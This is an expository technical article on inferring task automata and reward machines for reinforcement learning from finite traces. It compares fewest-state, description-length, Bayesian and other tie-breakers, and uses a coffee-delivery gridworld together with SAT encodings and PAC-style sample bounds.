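# Choosing among task automata that fit the same data: fewest states, description length and priors

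## Task automata, traces and the need for a tie-breaker

A task automaton is a finite-state machine that reads a sequence of events and determines whether, or how far, an agent has completed a task. A task such as "fetch a coffee and bring it to the office" needs one because the order of events matters. Whether a robot standing in the office has finished depends on where it went before. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and reward, use these automata to specify tasks and to give the agent a memory of what it has achieved. An engineer can write the automaton by hand, but often nobody has, and a program has to infer it from a finite record of episodes.

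Any finite record is consistent with infinitely many machines, and those machines differ on episodes outside the record. The learner (the program that infers the machine) therefore needs a tie-breaker, which is a rule for choosing one of them. The usual rule is to choose the machine with the fewest states. Explaining what that rule assumes and how the alternatives differ requires a few definitions and a small example.

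### Symbols, traces and machines

A task automaton takes symbols as input, but a robot's sensors produce coordinates or images. The engineer therefore supplies a labelling function, which turns each step of an episode into a symbol that records which high-level events happened at that step. A trace is the finite sequence of symbols from one episode, together with the label or rewards that the episode received.

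In the standard illustration, from *Reward Machines* by Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), an agent moves around a small grid that represents an office building. It picks up coffee on one square, delivers it on another, and breaks any decoration it steps on. In *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020) give a learner the Coffee task in this building, where an episode ends with reward 1 when the coffee arrives at the office and with reward 0 when a decoration breaks. Their symbols are sets of events because two things can happen on one square. A step on which nothing happens yields the empty set.

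A simplified version is enough here. The task is to get coffee and then reach the office, without ever touching the decoration. Each event has its own symbol, c for coffee, o for office and d for decoration, and steps without an event are left out of the trace. If the agent wanders, finds coffee, wanders again and reaches the office, the trace is "co".

A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, has a finite set of states, one of them the start state, and a transition function δ that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol. Some of its states are accepting. The DFA reads a trace symbol by symbol, moving as δ dictates, and accepts the trace if it finishes in an accepting state. Otherwise it rejects the trace. The set L(A) of all traces that a DFA A accepts is its language. The designer's machine, meaning the automaton that expresses the task its designer had in mind, has four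 states in this example:

| State | on c | on o | on d | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | has coffee | start | failed | no |
| has coffee | has coffee | done | failed | no |
| done | done | done | done | yes |
| failed | failed | failed | failed | no |

On "oco", the machine stays in *start*, moves to *has coffee*, then to *done*, and accepts. On "cdo", it moves to *has coffee* and then to *failed*, where the final o changes nothing. The *failed* state is a sink state, a rejecting state that the machine cannot leave, so the failure is permanent. The machine cannot leave *done* either, but the episode ends there, so breaking a decoration after the delivery does not count as part of the task.

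A reward machine outputs a number at each step, whereas a DFA accepts or rejects the whole trace at the end. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) defines a reward machine as a finite-state machine whose transitions carry rewards. The designer's DFA becomes a reward machine if the step that enters done gives a reward of 1 and every other step gives 0. The trace "co" then produces the rewards 0, 1, and "dco" produces 0, 0, 0. The number of states depends on the convention for end states, which varies. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat terminal states separately, so their machine for this task has two ordinary states, while Furelos-Blanco and colleagues count all four.

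The sample is the finite set of traces that the learner receives. A machine is consistent with the sample if it gives each trace its observed label or rewards. For a DFA A and a sample of accepted traces S⁺ and rejected traces S⁻, this means S⁺ ⊆ L(A) and S⁻ ∩ L(A) = ∅. For a reward machine H, it means H(λ) = ρ for every pair of a symbol sequence λ and a reward sequence ρ in the sample. In the first sample for the coffee task, "co" is accepted, and the empty trace, "c" and "o" are rejected.

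How much the learner can infer from a single episode depends on the feedback. Rewards of 0 and then 1 along "co" label two traces, "c" as unfinished and "co" as a success. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the method of Xu and colleagues, which observes an output after every prefix of a trace, with ordinary DFA learning, which gets one label for each whole trace.

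Accept and reject labels also don't distinguish an unfinished task from a failed one. The traces "c" and "d" are both rejected, although an agent can still succeed after producing "c" and cannot after producing "d". Furelos-Blanco and colleagues therefore sort traces into goal, dead-end and incomplete ones. A goal trace must end in the automaton's accepting state, a dead-end trace in its rejecting sink, and an incomplete trace in neither.

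### Smallest for a language, smallest for a sample

"The smallest machine" can have two meanings, and much of the appeal of counting states comes from the meaning that does not apply to learning from data.

Suppose first that someone knows the whole language, that is, the correct verdict on every possible trace. A continuation separates two traces if adding it to both produces one trace in the language and one outside it. Two traces are equivalent if no continuation separates them. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s that the number of equivalence classes equals the number of states in the smallest DFA for the language, and that this DFA is unique apart from the names of its states. The designer's language has four classes, represented by the empty trace, "c", "co" and "d". Adding "o" separates "c" from the empty trace, since "co" succeeds and "o" does not. Adding "o" also separates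 "c" from "d", and adding "co" separates the empty trace from "d". The trace "co" differs from the other three because it is the only one that is already a success. The smallest DFA for the designer's language therefore has four states, and there is only one way to connect them.

*DFAMiner* (Dell'Erba, Li and Schewe, 2024) treats a finite sample as a function with three values: accept, reject and, for every trace not in the sample, don't care. A DFA must accept or reject every trace, so it has to turn each "don't care" into one or the other. Each way of doing so that yields a regular language has its own unique smallest DFA, and several of these DFAs may tie for the fewest states overall.

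The first sample shows how ties arise. A learner generalises by merging prefixes, which means sending them to the same state. It cannot merge the empty trace with "c", because the sample rejects "o" and accepts "co". It cannot merge either of them with "co", which the sample accepts, so these three prefixes need three states. The prefix "o" conflicts with neither the empty trace nor "c", since the sample contains no continuation of "o". If the learner sends "o" back to the start state, an early visit to the office changes nothing, as the designer intended. If it sends "o" to the state of "c", then "oo" counts as success, and the agent can do the task by visiting the office twice. Both choices give three-state machines that fit all four traces, as do others. Compatibility in an incomplete sample is not transitive, unlike equivalence under a known language. Here the empty trace is compatible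 with "o", and "o" with "c", but the empty trace is not compatible with "c".

So there can be more than one fewest-state machine, meaning a consistent machine with as few states as any other consistent machine. In *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification*, Ulyantsev, Zakirzyanov and Shalyto (2016) measured how often such ties occur. They generated random DFAs with five to twelve states over two symbols, drew labelled strings from them, and searched for every smallest consistent DFA. With five strings per state of the original machine, between 77 and 100 of the 100 problems at each size had more than one solution. With ten strings per state, between 25 and 52 did, and with 25 strings per state, between 5 and 20 did.

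These rates come from random automata, and the rates for real tasks may well differ. But the count is conservative in one respect, because it does not separately count machines that differ only in transitions no string in the sample uses. Such transitions could lead to any state without affecting consistency, so Ulyantsev and colleagues forced them all to loop. In the first coffee sample, no string uses any transition on d.

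### Two extremes that fit the data

One way to fit a sample is to memorise it. DFA learners usually start from a prefix tree, which has one state for each prefix of a trace in the sample. For the first sample the tree has four states, for the empty trace, "c", "o" and "co". If every missing transition goes to a rejecting sink, the resulting DFA accepts only "co". It rejects "oco", in which the agent merely passed through the office before fetching the coffee, and "cco", in which it crossed the coffee square twice. Removing redundant states leaves four, as many as the designer's machine has, so memorising a sample this small takes no extra states.

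A prefix tree can become very large. Dell'Erba and colleagues built prefix trees for samples from parity games, a class of two-player games that matters in program verification. With six symbols and traces of length ten, the tree had 20,689,546 states. Merging the states that behave identically cut this to 2,533, but the smaller automaton still records the sample exactly and generalises to nothing outside it, so compression alone doesn't show that a learner has found the rule behind the data.

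When the sample contains only successes, a learner can also go to the opposite extreme and choose a machine that accepts everything. If the whole sample is "co", a machine with a single accepting state that loops on every symbol fits it. This machine also accepts "d", the empty trace and every other trace, and no machine has fewer states. Bordais and Neider (2025), in *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting*, observe that neither this machine nor the one that accepts exactly the sample offers any insight into the data. Samples with only successes are common enough in practice, because failures can be hard or unrealistic to collect. They mention self-driving cars as an example.

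One rejected trace is enough to exclude the machine that accepts everything. In the first sample, the empty trace does this. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, get a similar safeguard when the learner sees how an optimal agent behaves but not the rewards. If the agent acts differently in the same place after two different sequences of events, those sequences must lead to different states of the machine, so a single such pair rules out a one-state machine.

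A machine is permissive where it accepts traces that the designer would reject, and strict where it rejects traces that the designer would accept. The one-state machine is as permissive as possible, while the memorising tree is strict on every success outside the sample. A machine can also be permissive on some traces and strict on others.

### Why consistency cannot choose

More data does not remove the need for a tie-breaker. If any DFA is allowed, a finite sample never determines whether an unseen trace should be accepted. For any trace w outside the sample, adding w to the prefix tree as an accepted trace and completing the tree gives a consistent DFA that accepts w, and adding it as a rejected trace gives one that rejects w. Restricting the class of machines helps a little. If the machine cannot leave its accepting state, as Furelos-Blanco and colleagues require, then the success of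 "co" implies that "coc" also succeeds, but leaves "dco" undetermined.

That is the trace a designer would worry about. A copy of the designer's machine in which d never changes the state agrees with the original on all four traces of the first sample. The two disagree on "dco", where the agent breaks the decoration and then delivers the coffee, and an agent that trains on the copy will treat the decoration as ordinary floor. Adding "dco" to the sample as a rejected trace eliminates the copy and many other machines, but infinitely many still fit the sample.

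Even unlimited experience would not settle some disagreements between machines. A trace is attainable if it can occur in the given environment. Xu and colleagues note that several reward machines can encode the same reward function, agreeing on every attainable trace and differing on the rest. If the decoration stands in a sealed room, no trace with a d is attainable, so no episode can distinguish the designer's machine from the copy that ignores d. The difference is harmless in that building, but not when someone reuses the machine in a building where the door is open.

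Something other than fit must therefore decide, and the literature contains five main proposals:

- Take a machine with the fewest states, as Xu and colleagues do in what they describe as an Occam's razor strategy, and as Corazza and colleagues still do in 2026.
- Take the machine that gives the shortest total description, counting both the machine and whatever it leaves unexplained; the score in Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, which adds the length of a hypothesis to penalties for the examples it fails to cover, has this shape.
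- Put a prior probability on every machine before the data arrive and let the data revise it, the Bayesian approach that *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) applies to a coffee gridworld.
- Take the strictest machine the data allow, which for Bordais and Neider means a language-minimal one: no machine within a fixed bound on states accepts a proper subset of its traces and still fits the sample.
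- Take the machine that is most useful to the agent, whether because its best policy earns the most reward or because its states best predict what the agent will observe next, two criteria that Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Machines*, weigh against the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards.

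## The case for the fewest states

The rule of fewest states is so common that its users seldom argue for it at length. Xu and colleagues justify it in one sentence, which appeals to Occam's razor and adds only that the rule guarantees convergence. A fuller argument starts from the fact that a task automaton's states are its memory, so each extra state marks one more way in which the past matters. The coffee state, for instance, is there only because the sample rejects "o" and accepts "co". A learner that adds states only when the sample requires them never draws a distinction without evidence.

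That argument is weaker than it sounds, because merging two histories also requires an assumption. If we send "d" back to the start state, we assume that a broken decoration changes nothing, and the first sample supports that assumption no better than its opposite.

Small machines are also easier to check. An engineer can compare the four rows of the designer's table with the intended task in about a minute, but could not do the same for a prefix tree with thousands of states. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues treat an automaton's states as levels of completion and its edge labels as subgoals. This interpretation helps a person only if there are few levels and few subgoals.

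A smaller machine also leaves the agent with less to learn. A q-function is a table that estimates, for every place and action, how much reward the agent can still collect. Q-learning for reward machines (QRM) keeps one q-function per machine state, since the best move from a square depends on whether the agent already has the coffee. The office building is a grid of 9 by 12 squares with four possible moves, so each machine state adds 432 entries. Xu and colleagues prove that if two states output the same rewards on every continuation, their optimal q-functions are identical, so learning them separately is wasted effort.

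Two things limit this benefit. First, QRM updates the q-functions of all states after every step, using the reward that the machine would have output in each, so extra states add more to the computation than to the experience needed. Second, the theorem covers only states that agree on every continuation, but a fewest-state learner also merges states that may differ on continuations missing from the sample.

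### Learning the machine while acting on it

The convergence argument belongs to a particular algorithm, joint inference of reward machines and policies (JIRP), in which Xu and colleagues have an agent learn its task and its behaviour together. It works as follows:

1. Start with any hypothesis machine, one q-function for each of its states, and an empty sample.
2. Run an episode. At each step the hypothesis's current state selects the q-function, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes a random one. The hypothesis then moves on the observed symbol, and the q-functions change accordingly.
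3. Compare the rewards from the episode with the rewards that the hypothesis outputs on the same symbols. If they agree, return to step 2.
4. If they differ, add the trace to the sample, infer a new fewest-state machine consistent with the whole sample, reset the q-functions and return to step 2.

JIRP discards every trace that the current hypothesis predicted correctly, so the sample contains only traces that contradicted a hypothesis. A new hypothesis can therefore be wrong about a trace that the previous one predicted correctly, and the agent has to encounter that trace again before it can be added to the sample.

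In the coffee task, the designer's automaton needs only three states as a reward machine, because *done* and *failed* both output 0 forever and can share a state. Suppose the learner's first hypothesis has a single state and always outputs 0. The agent then happens to fetch coffee and reach the office, and receives 0 and then 1. One state can still fit this trace if the machine outputs 1 on every visit to the office. An agent that trains on this machine walks straight to the office and receives 0. The learner now needs two states, one for before the coffee and one for after, and a solver might let d loop in both.

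The agent then breaks the decoration, delivers the coffee and receives 0, 0, 0. Two states still suffice. The symbol d can lead to the coffee state and c can lead from there back to the start, so that "dco" ends with an unrewarded visit to the office. This machine outputs 1 on "do", so the learner has to add a third state only after the agent tries "do" and receives no reward.

The agent loses its q-functions each time it adopts a new hypothesis. To reduce this loss, Xu and colleagues collect contradictions over a batch of 30 or 100 episodes before inferring a new machine, and copy the q-function of an old state to any equivalent state of the new machine. Both changes preserve the convergence guarantee.

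### Why the process settles

Let A be the machine that encodes the true rewards, with |A| states. The sample only grows, because JIRP never deletes a trace and each contradiction adds a new one. A is consistent with every sample, so a fewest-state hypothesis never has more than |A| states. The hypotheses also never get smaller, because a smaller machine that fits the larger sample would also have fitted the earlier one, and the learner would have chosen it then. In the run above, the sizes are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. No hypothesis is repeated, because each later one has to fit the trace that refuted the earlier one.

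Only finitely many machines have at most |A| states, given a finite alphabet and finitely many reward values. Each new hypothesis is one of these machines and differs from all earlier ones, so after some episode the hypothesis never changes again.

The last hypothesis, H, must also be correct. Exploration gives every available action a positive probability at every step, so with probability 1 the agent eventually produces every attainable trace that fits into an episode. H therefore agrees with A on all of those traces, and the two could disagree only on longer ones. Xu and colleagues rule this out by proving that if H and A disagree on any attainable trace, they disagree on one of length at most 2^|M| · (|H| + |A| + 2) − 1, where |M| is the number of states of the environment. The proof builds a DFA that accepts exactly the attainable traces, which can take 2^|M| states, and combines it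 with each machine. The bound then follows because two DFAs with m and n states and different languages differ on some word of length at most m + n − 1.

Because |H| ≤ |A|, the theorem follows. If every episode may last at least

2^(|M|+1) · (|A| + 1) − 1

steps, then JIRP converges with probability 1 to an optimal policy in the limit.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and meeting it is impractical even for toy problems. If each of the 108 squares of the office grid counts as one environment state and A has three states, the theorem requires episodes of about 2.6 × 10³³ steps, whereas Xu and colleagues used 1,000. The theorem's guarantee also holds only "in the limit", with no bound on the time needed. That time may be long, because the agent gathers its evidence while following the hypothesis that the evidence is supposed to test. Parac and colleagues warn that traces from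 a policy that exploits a given machine concentrate on near-optimal paths and lack diversity.

The experiments don't test the rule of fewest states. In the driving task, Xu and colleagues replaced the exact search with a version of RPNI, a fast procedure that merges the states of a prefix tree one pair at a time and keeps each merge that stays consistent with the data. RPNI is not guaranteed to find a smallest machine, and the convergence theorem does not cover it. The results are still good evidence for learning some reward machine, because JIRP reached optimal policies within 100,000 training steps, while two baselines without a learned machine earned almost no reward after as many as two million.

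### Other orders that converge

The convergence proof needs an order on machines in which every machine has only finitely many others before it. It doesn't depend on the number of states being a good measure of simplicity. Löding, Madhusudan and Neider (2015) prove this in general in *Abstract Learning Frameworks for Synthesis*, which Xu and colleagues cite for Occam's razor. They define a complexity ordering as a ranking, with ties allowed, in which only finitely many hypotheses rank at or below any given one. If a correct hypothesis exists and the learner receives a counterexample to every wrong proposal, then a learner that always proposes a lowest-ranked consistent hypothesis reaches a correct one after finitely many corrections. They remark that simplicity is not the technical reason for convergence.

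So even a perverse order would work, such as one that puts all ten-state machines first and ranks the rest by number of states. On the coffee task, a learner using this order ends up with a ten-state machine that is right about every attainable trace, though most of its states are redundant. The episode-length condition changes from 2^|M| · (2|A| + 2) − 1 to 2^|M| · (|A| + 12) − 1, which is less than double for a three-state task. Ranking machines by description length in bits also works, because there are only finitely many bit strings of any given length.

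If episodes have a fixed length, even a learner without an order will eventually stop meeting contradictions, as long as it stays consistent with its sample. There are only finitely many traces of that length, and each contradiction adds a new one to the sample. This holds even for a learner that memorises the sample. With a bound on size, agreement on traces within an episode also extends to all longer traces. A memorising machine may be wrong on those, because the coffee task has infinitely many successes ("co", "cco", "ccco" and so on) and the machine has seen only some of them.

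Convergence is therefore a reason to use some well-behaved order, but not a reason to prefer the number of states over its rivals. It also doesn't settle how to treat unattainable traces, as in the building where the decoration stands in a sealed room. Counting states might have an advantage before the learner converges, when the sample is small, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

### How a solver finds the smallest machine

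The rule is also popular for a practical reason, which is that good software exists for it. Finding a fewest-state consistent machine is NP-hard, and *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) shows that it remains so even when the sample consists of all the prefixes of one binary string. But task automata are small, and exact search is often feasible at that size. The office tasks of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, for example, need four to six states.

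The standard method uses a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the learner writes a formula that is satisfiable exactly when there is a machine with k states consistent with the data. The first satisfiable formula gives the smallest k, and the satisfying assignment describes a machine of that size.

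Heule and Verwer, in *Exact DFA Identification Using SAT Solvers*, introduced the encoding that most later work uses, and Ulyantsev and colleagues restate it in full. It treats the problem as colouring the prefix tree with k colours, where prefixes of the same colour share a state. There are three kinds of variable. The variable x(v, i) is true if prefix v ends in state i, y(a, i, j) is true if symbol a leads from state i to state j, and z(i) is true if state i is accepting. The main clauses are these:

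| Clause | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x(v, 1) ∨ … ∨ x(v, k) | every prefix v ends in some state |
| x(v, i) → z(i), for each accepted v | accepted traces end in accepting states |
| x(v, i) → ¬z(i), for each rejected v | rejected traces end in rejecting states |
| x(u, i) ∧ x(ua, j) → y(a, i, j) | the transitions follow the prefixes |
| y(a, i, j) → ¬y(a, i, h), for j ≠ h | no symbol leads from one state to two |
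| y(a, i, 1) ∨ … ∨ y(a, i, k) | every symbol leads somewhere from every state |

On the first coffee sample, k = 1 fails because the only state would have to be both accepting and rejecting. With k = 2, the empty trace and "c" would have to share the one rejecting state, and o would then lead from that state to two states, which violates the fifth clause. With k = 3, the formula is satisfiable.

Heule and Verwer shorten the search by looking for a clique, a set of prefixes in which every pair conflicts. No two members can share a state, so the clique's size is a lower bound on k. In the coffee sample, the empty trace, "c" and "co" form a clique, so the solver can start at k = 3.

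Removing symmetry also helps. Renaming a machine's states doesn't change its behaviour, but a solver treats each renaming as a separate candidate, and a machine with k states has k! of them. Ulyantsev and colleagues add clauses that force the solver to number the states in the order a breadth-first search from the start state reaches them, taking symbols alphabetically, which leaves one numbering per machine. On random problems with 13 states, the average time fell from 1,146 seconds with the clique method to 196 seconds. These clauses remove duplicates of the same machine but don't affect ties between machines with different languages.

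The encoding is easy to extend. Ulyantsev and colleagues let the solver flip up to K labels to allow for errors in the data. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (2022) looks for several DFAs at once. Every DFA must accept each positive example, and at least one must reject each negative example. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) has the solver find the labelling function along with the transitions. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) uses constraint solving to find minimal machines when the rewards are noisy, and again proves convergence to an optimal policy in the limit.

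A weakness of increasing k step by step is that the search never ends if no consistent machine exists. That can happen when faulty sensors give the same symbols to two episodes with different rewards. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022), which runs JIRP's loop with uncertain labels, suggests capping the number of states and falling back on the last valid machine.

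### Fewest states, then fewest rules

ISA, the learner of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, also finds a smallest automaton, but by a different method. It uses ILASP, a system that searches for the smallest set of logical rules that covers a set of examples. ISA supplies the states as fixed background knowledge, initially just a start state, an accepting state and, if the agent has met a dead end, a rejecting state. ILASP then learns only the edges between different states and the conditions on them. If no set of rules covers the traces, ISA adds a state and runs ILASP again.

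The resulting automaton has the fewest states possible under a cap, κ, on the number of edges from one state to another. In the office experiments, κ was 1 and cycles were not allowed, so the automata were the smallest only within those limits. ISA also has a convergence theorem, but its proof relies only on the set of allowed automata being finite, not on their order of preference.

Unlike JIRP, ISA has a second tie-breaker: among automata with the same states, it takes one with the fewest rules. An edge without a condition counts as one rule, and the agent follows it whatever happens. On the first coffee sample, the solution with the fewest rules under the basic encoding has two unconditional edges, from the start to a middle state and then to the accepting state. This automaton defines the task as "any two events", yet it fits all four traces, and the preference for fewest states does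 not rule it out. ISA's own traces also record the steps without events, so the agent's ordinary wandering would soon produce a trace that contradicts it.

### A tie among 1,458 machines

Counting states still leaves 1,458 machines that fit the first sample. Three states (the start, the coffee state after "c" and the accepting state after "co") and three symbols (c, o and d) give nine transitions. The sample fixes two of them, c from the start and o from the coffee state. The transition on o from the start has the two options already described, the start and the coffee state. No trace uses the other six transitions, so each can lead to any of the three states. The total is therefore 2 × 3⁶ = 1,458.

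No two of them differ only in the names of their states, because the traces "c" and "co" fix which state is which. In each machine, all three states are reachable and distinguishable, so it is the smallest DFA for its language. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the 1,458 machines therefore have 1,458 different languages. They disagree on traces that matter, such as "dco", the delivery after a broken decoration, which 918 machines accept and 540 reject. The designer's machine is not among them, because it has four states.

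The number of machines depends on the alphabet. Ulyantsev and colleagues use only the symbols that occur in the sample, and the first sample contains no d. With only c and o, three free transitions remain and the count drops to 2 × 3³ = 54, but these machines cannot classify a trace that contains a decoration.

In the SAT encoding, the last clause in the table above requires each free transition to lead somewhere, but no clause determines where. The destination depends on which assignment the solver finds first, unless the programmer adds a default, and programmers have added different ones. *Predicate Logic as a Modeling Language* (2013) describes completing a prefix tree by adding the missing transitions and labelling the undecided states arbitrarily. Ulyantsev and colleagues impose self-loops, which reduce the 1,458 candidates to two. The software library *dfa-identify* returns some fewest-state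 DFA by default and has an option that prefers the most self-loops. On the first sample, that preference selects only the copy of the designer's machine that ignores decorations. ISA also stays in the same state when no edge applies, but it gives priority to having few rules. The RPNI variant of Xu and colleagues sends missing transitions to an extra sink state with a fixed but arbitrary output.

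The table compares three of these defaults with the designer's intention on traces outside the sample, taking the sink's output to be 0.

| Machine | "cco" | "dco" | "oo" |
|---|---|---|---|
| designer's machine | success | failure | no success |
| most self-loops | success | success | no success |
| missing transitions to a sink | failure | failure | no success |
| fewest rules | success | success | success |

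Once the agent has the coffee, the designer's machine loops on c (the coffee square) and goes to a sink on d (the decoration). No uniform default for unseen events could reproduce both transitions. Self-loops would let the agent cross the decoration without failing, and a sink would make a second pass over the coffee square fatal.

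## What learning theory says for small automata

In the coffee task, 1,458 three-state machines fit the four traces, so a designer will want to know how many traces it takes until every machine that still fits is nearly right. In *Occam's Razor* (1987), Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues gave an answer that requires only a count of the possible machines. They presented it as support for choosing simple hypotheses, but philosophers still dispute whether it is.

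### A bound from counting

Suppose that someone draws m traces independently from one fixed probability distribution, and that the designer's machine labels each of them. The error of a machine is the probability that it disagrees with the designer's machine about one more trace from the same distribution. Let H be a finite class of machines that the learner fixes before seeing the data. In its simplest form, the theorem is that if

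m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every machine in H that is consistent with the sample has error at most ε.

To prove this, we call a machine bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad machine gives a random trace the right label with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all m independent traces with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The probability that at least one bad machine fits the sample is no greater than the sum of the probabilities for each bad machine. H contains at most |H| bad machines, so this sum is at most |H| · e^(−εm), which is no more than δ when m satisfies the condition above.

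The proof doesn't use the number of states or require H to contain the designer's machine. If H doesn't contain it, there may be no machine in H that fits the sample, but the guarantee covers any that does.

A DFA with n states and k symbols has kn transitions, each with n possible destinations, and each of its n states either accepts or rejects. With the start state fixed, there are at most n^(kn) · 2^n such machines. This count includes smaller machines padded with unreachable states, and it counts most machines several times because their states can be numbered in different ways. With the three coffee symbols c, o and d, the count is 157,464 for three states and 268,435,456 for four. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires 150 traces at three states and 225 at four. The required sample grows by only half while the class grows about 1,700-fold, because the bound depends on the logarithm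 of |H|.

A fewest-state learner never returns a machine larger than the designer's, so 225 traces are enough for the coffee task even if the learner is not given the four-state limit in advance. The theorem also covers reward machines if we treat each episode as one draw and count it as an error when any of its rewards is wrong. A three-state reward machine with rewards of 0 and 1 has 3⁹ · 2⁹ possible tables, which raises the requirement from 150 to 192 episodes.

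An error of up to 10 per cent can still include a serious mistake. The copy of the designer's machine that ignores decorations is wrong only when the agent breaks one before completing a delivery. If that happens in one trace in a hundred, the copy has an error of 1 per cent, and a sample of 225 traces has about a one in ten chance of containing no such trace. In that case the three-state copy fits the sample, so a fewest-state learner cannot return the designer's four-state machine.

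To rule out the copy with the theorem, the designer would have to set ε below 0.01, which requires more than 2,240 traces. But a designer who already suspects this mistake needs only 299 traces for a 95 per cent chance of seeing an example of it. The theorem requires more traces because its guarantee covers every bad machine in the class at once.

### When symbols are sets of events

Many task automata read the set of propositions that hold at each step, rather than a single event. A proposition is a statement such as "the agent is at the office". With p propositions there are 2^p possible symbols, and each state needs a transition for every symbol. The table shows how many traces the theorem then requires, again for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

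| Input at each step | Symbols | Three states | Four states |
|---|---|---|---|
| one of three events | 3 | 150 | 225 |
| any set of 3 propositions | 8 | 315 | 502 |
| any set of 5 propositions | 32 | 1,106 | 1,833 |
| any set of 10 propositions | 1,024 | 33,801 | 56,841 |

A ten-state machine that reads one of three events needs 791 traces, fewer than a three-state machine that reads subsets of five propositions. So the number of states is a poor guide to the size of the class when the alphabet is large.

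Restricting the conditions on transitions reduces the number of traces required far more than removing a state does. Suppose that at most one edge leads from any state to any other, as in the office experiments with ISA. Suppose also that an edge's condition can only list propositions that must be true and propositions that must be false, and that the machine stays in its current state when no edge applies. With ten propositions there are 3¹⁰ such conditions, so each of the 12 ordered pairs of different states has 3¹⁰ + 1 options, including no edge. The requirement for four states drops from 56,841 traces to 1,377. However, this class excludes any task that needs an edge with an "or" in its condition.

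Learning theorists also measure a class by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of traces that the class can label in every possible way. This measure works for infinite classes too. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) notes that the VC dimension of a finite class H is at most log₂ |H|, because labelling d traces in every way takes 2^d machines. Ishigami and Tani showed in the 1990s that the VC dimension of DFAs with n states and k ≥ 2 symbols grows like (k − 1) · n · log₂ n. The logarithm of our count grows like k · n · log₂ n, which is larger because we count machines separately even when they differ only in the names of their states. For large automata, this logarithm is therefore not far above the VC dimension.

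For small automata, the count is a better tool than the VC dimension. Four-state machines over c, o and d can send the empty trace, "c", "o" and "d" to four different states and label those states in any way, so their VC dimension is at least 4. In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) restate a VC-based bound that Blumer and colleagues proved in 1989. For a class of dimension d, it requires at least (8d/ε) · log₂(13/ε) traces. Even with d = 4 and ε = 0.1, that is 2,248 traces, ten times as many as the count requires.

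### Learners that only come close to the smallest

Finding the smallest consistent hypothesis is often too slow, so Blumer and colleagues asked how far a learner may fall short of it and still predict well. They called a learner that stays within the permitted limits an Occam algorithm. In the form that Keinath-Esmail and Louis give, it runs in time polynomial in the length of the sample and returns a consistent hypothesis of at most

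ℓ^c · m^α bits,

where ℓ is the length of the target's description, and c ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ α < 1 are constants.

Requiring α < 1 ensures that a large enough sample meets the theorem's condition. Fewer than 2^(b+1) hypotheses have descriptions of at most b bits, so ln |H| grows no faster than m^α, and the sample size m eventually overtakes it. A prefix tree that memorises the sample can grow in proportion to m, which corresponds to α = 1, and then the condition may fail however large the sample is.

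Exact search for the fewest states meets the limit on size, but not the limit on time unless P = NP. Pitt and Warmuth (1993) proved in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a consistent DFA with fewer than opt^r states for any constant r, where opt is the smallest possible number. Dumitru and colleagues cite a 2014 result that rules out even a guarantee within a factor of N^(1−γ) of the smallest, for any γ > 0, where N is the size of the sample. The prefix tree, which memorises the sample, comes within a factor proportional to N, so a fast algorithm cannot guarantee a much better factor in the worst case.

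Pitt and Warmuth note that their result does not prove DFAs unlearnable, since a learner might predict well with a very large machine. Raymond Board and Pitt proved in 1990 that such a learner can be turned into an Occam algorithm. Their theorem applies to any class in which one can quickly change a hypothesis on a finite list of exceptions, and Keinath-Esmail confirms that DFAs over a fixed alphabet are such a class. The construction runs the learner on traces drawn at random from the sample itself, with a permitted error that shrinks as the sample grows. The resulting machine is wrong on only a small fraction of the sample, and the exception list corrects those traces. The list grows more slowly than the sample, so the corrected machine stays within an Occam algorithm's size limit.

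In Board and Pitt's version, the limit on size also depended on δ, and Keinath-Esmail removed that dependence. For DFAs in general, however, the converse probably never applies, because Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that under standard cryptographic assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring certain large numbers, no efficient algorithm can learn DFAs from random examples.

These worst cases are not a practical problem for a task with four states and three symbols, because a computer can check all 268 million possible automata against the sample.

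### What the theorem rewards

Suppose an engineer knows before collecting any data that breaking a decoration ends the task in failure, that a delivery ends it in success, and that two further states are enough to track progress. The accepting state and the failure sink then have no free transitions, and d leads from both progress states to the sink. Only the transitions on c and o from the two progress states remain open, which gives 4⁴ = 256 machines. The theorem requires 86 traces for this class, compared with 150 for the class of all three-state machines, even though every machine in the engineer's class has four states.

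The theorem gives a tighter bound when the class of machines is small and fixed in advance. Learners often define the class by fixing a code for machines and considering only short codewords, but any code works if nobody adjusts it after seeing the data. Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, gives the example of a sparse set of very long programs, which has the same bound as an equally small set of short ones.

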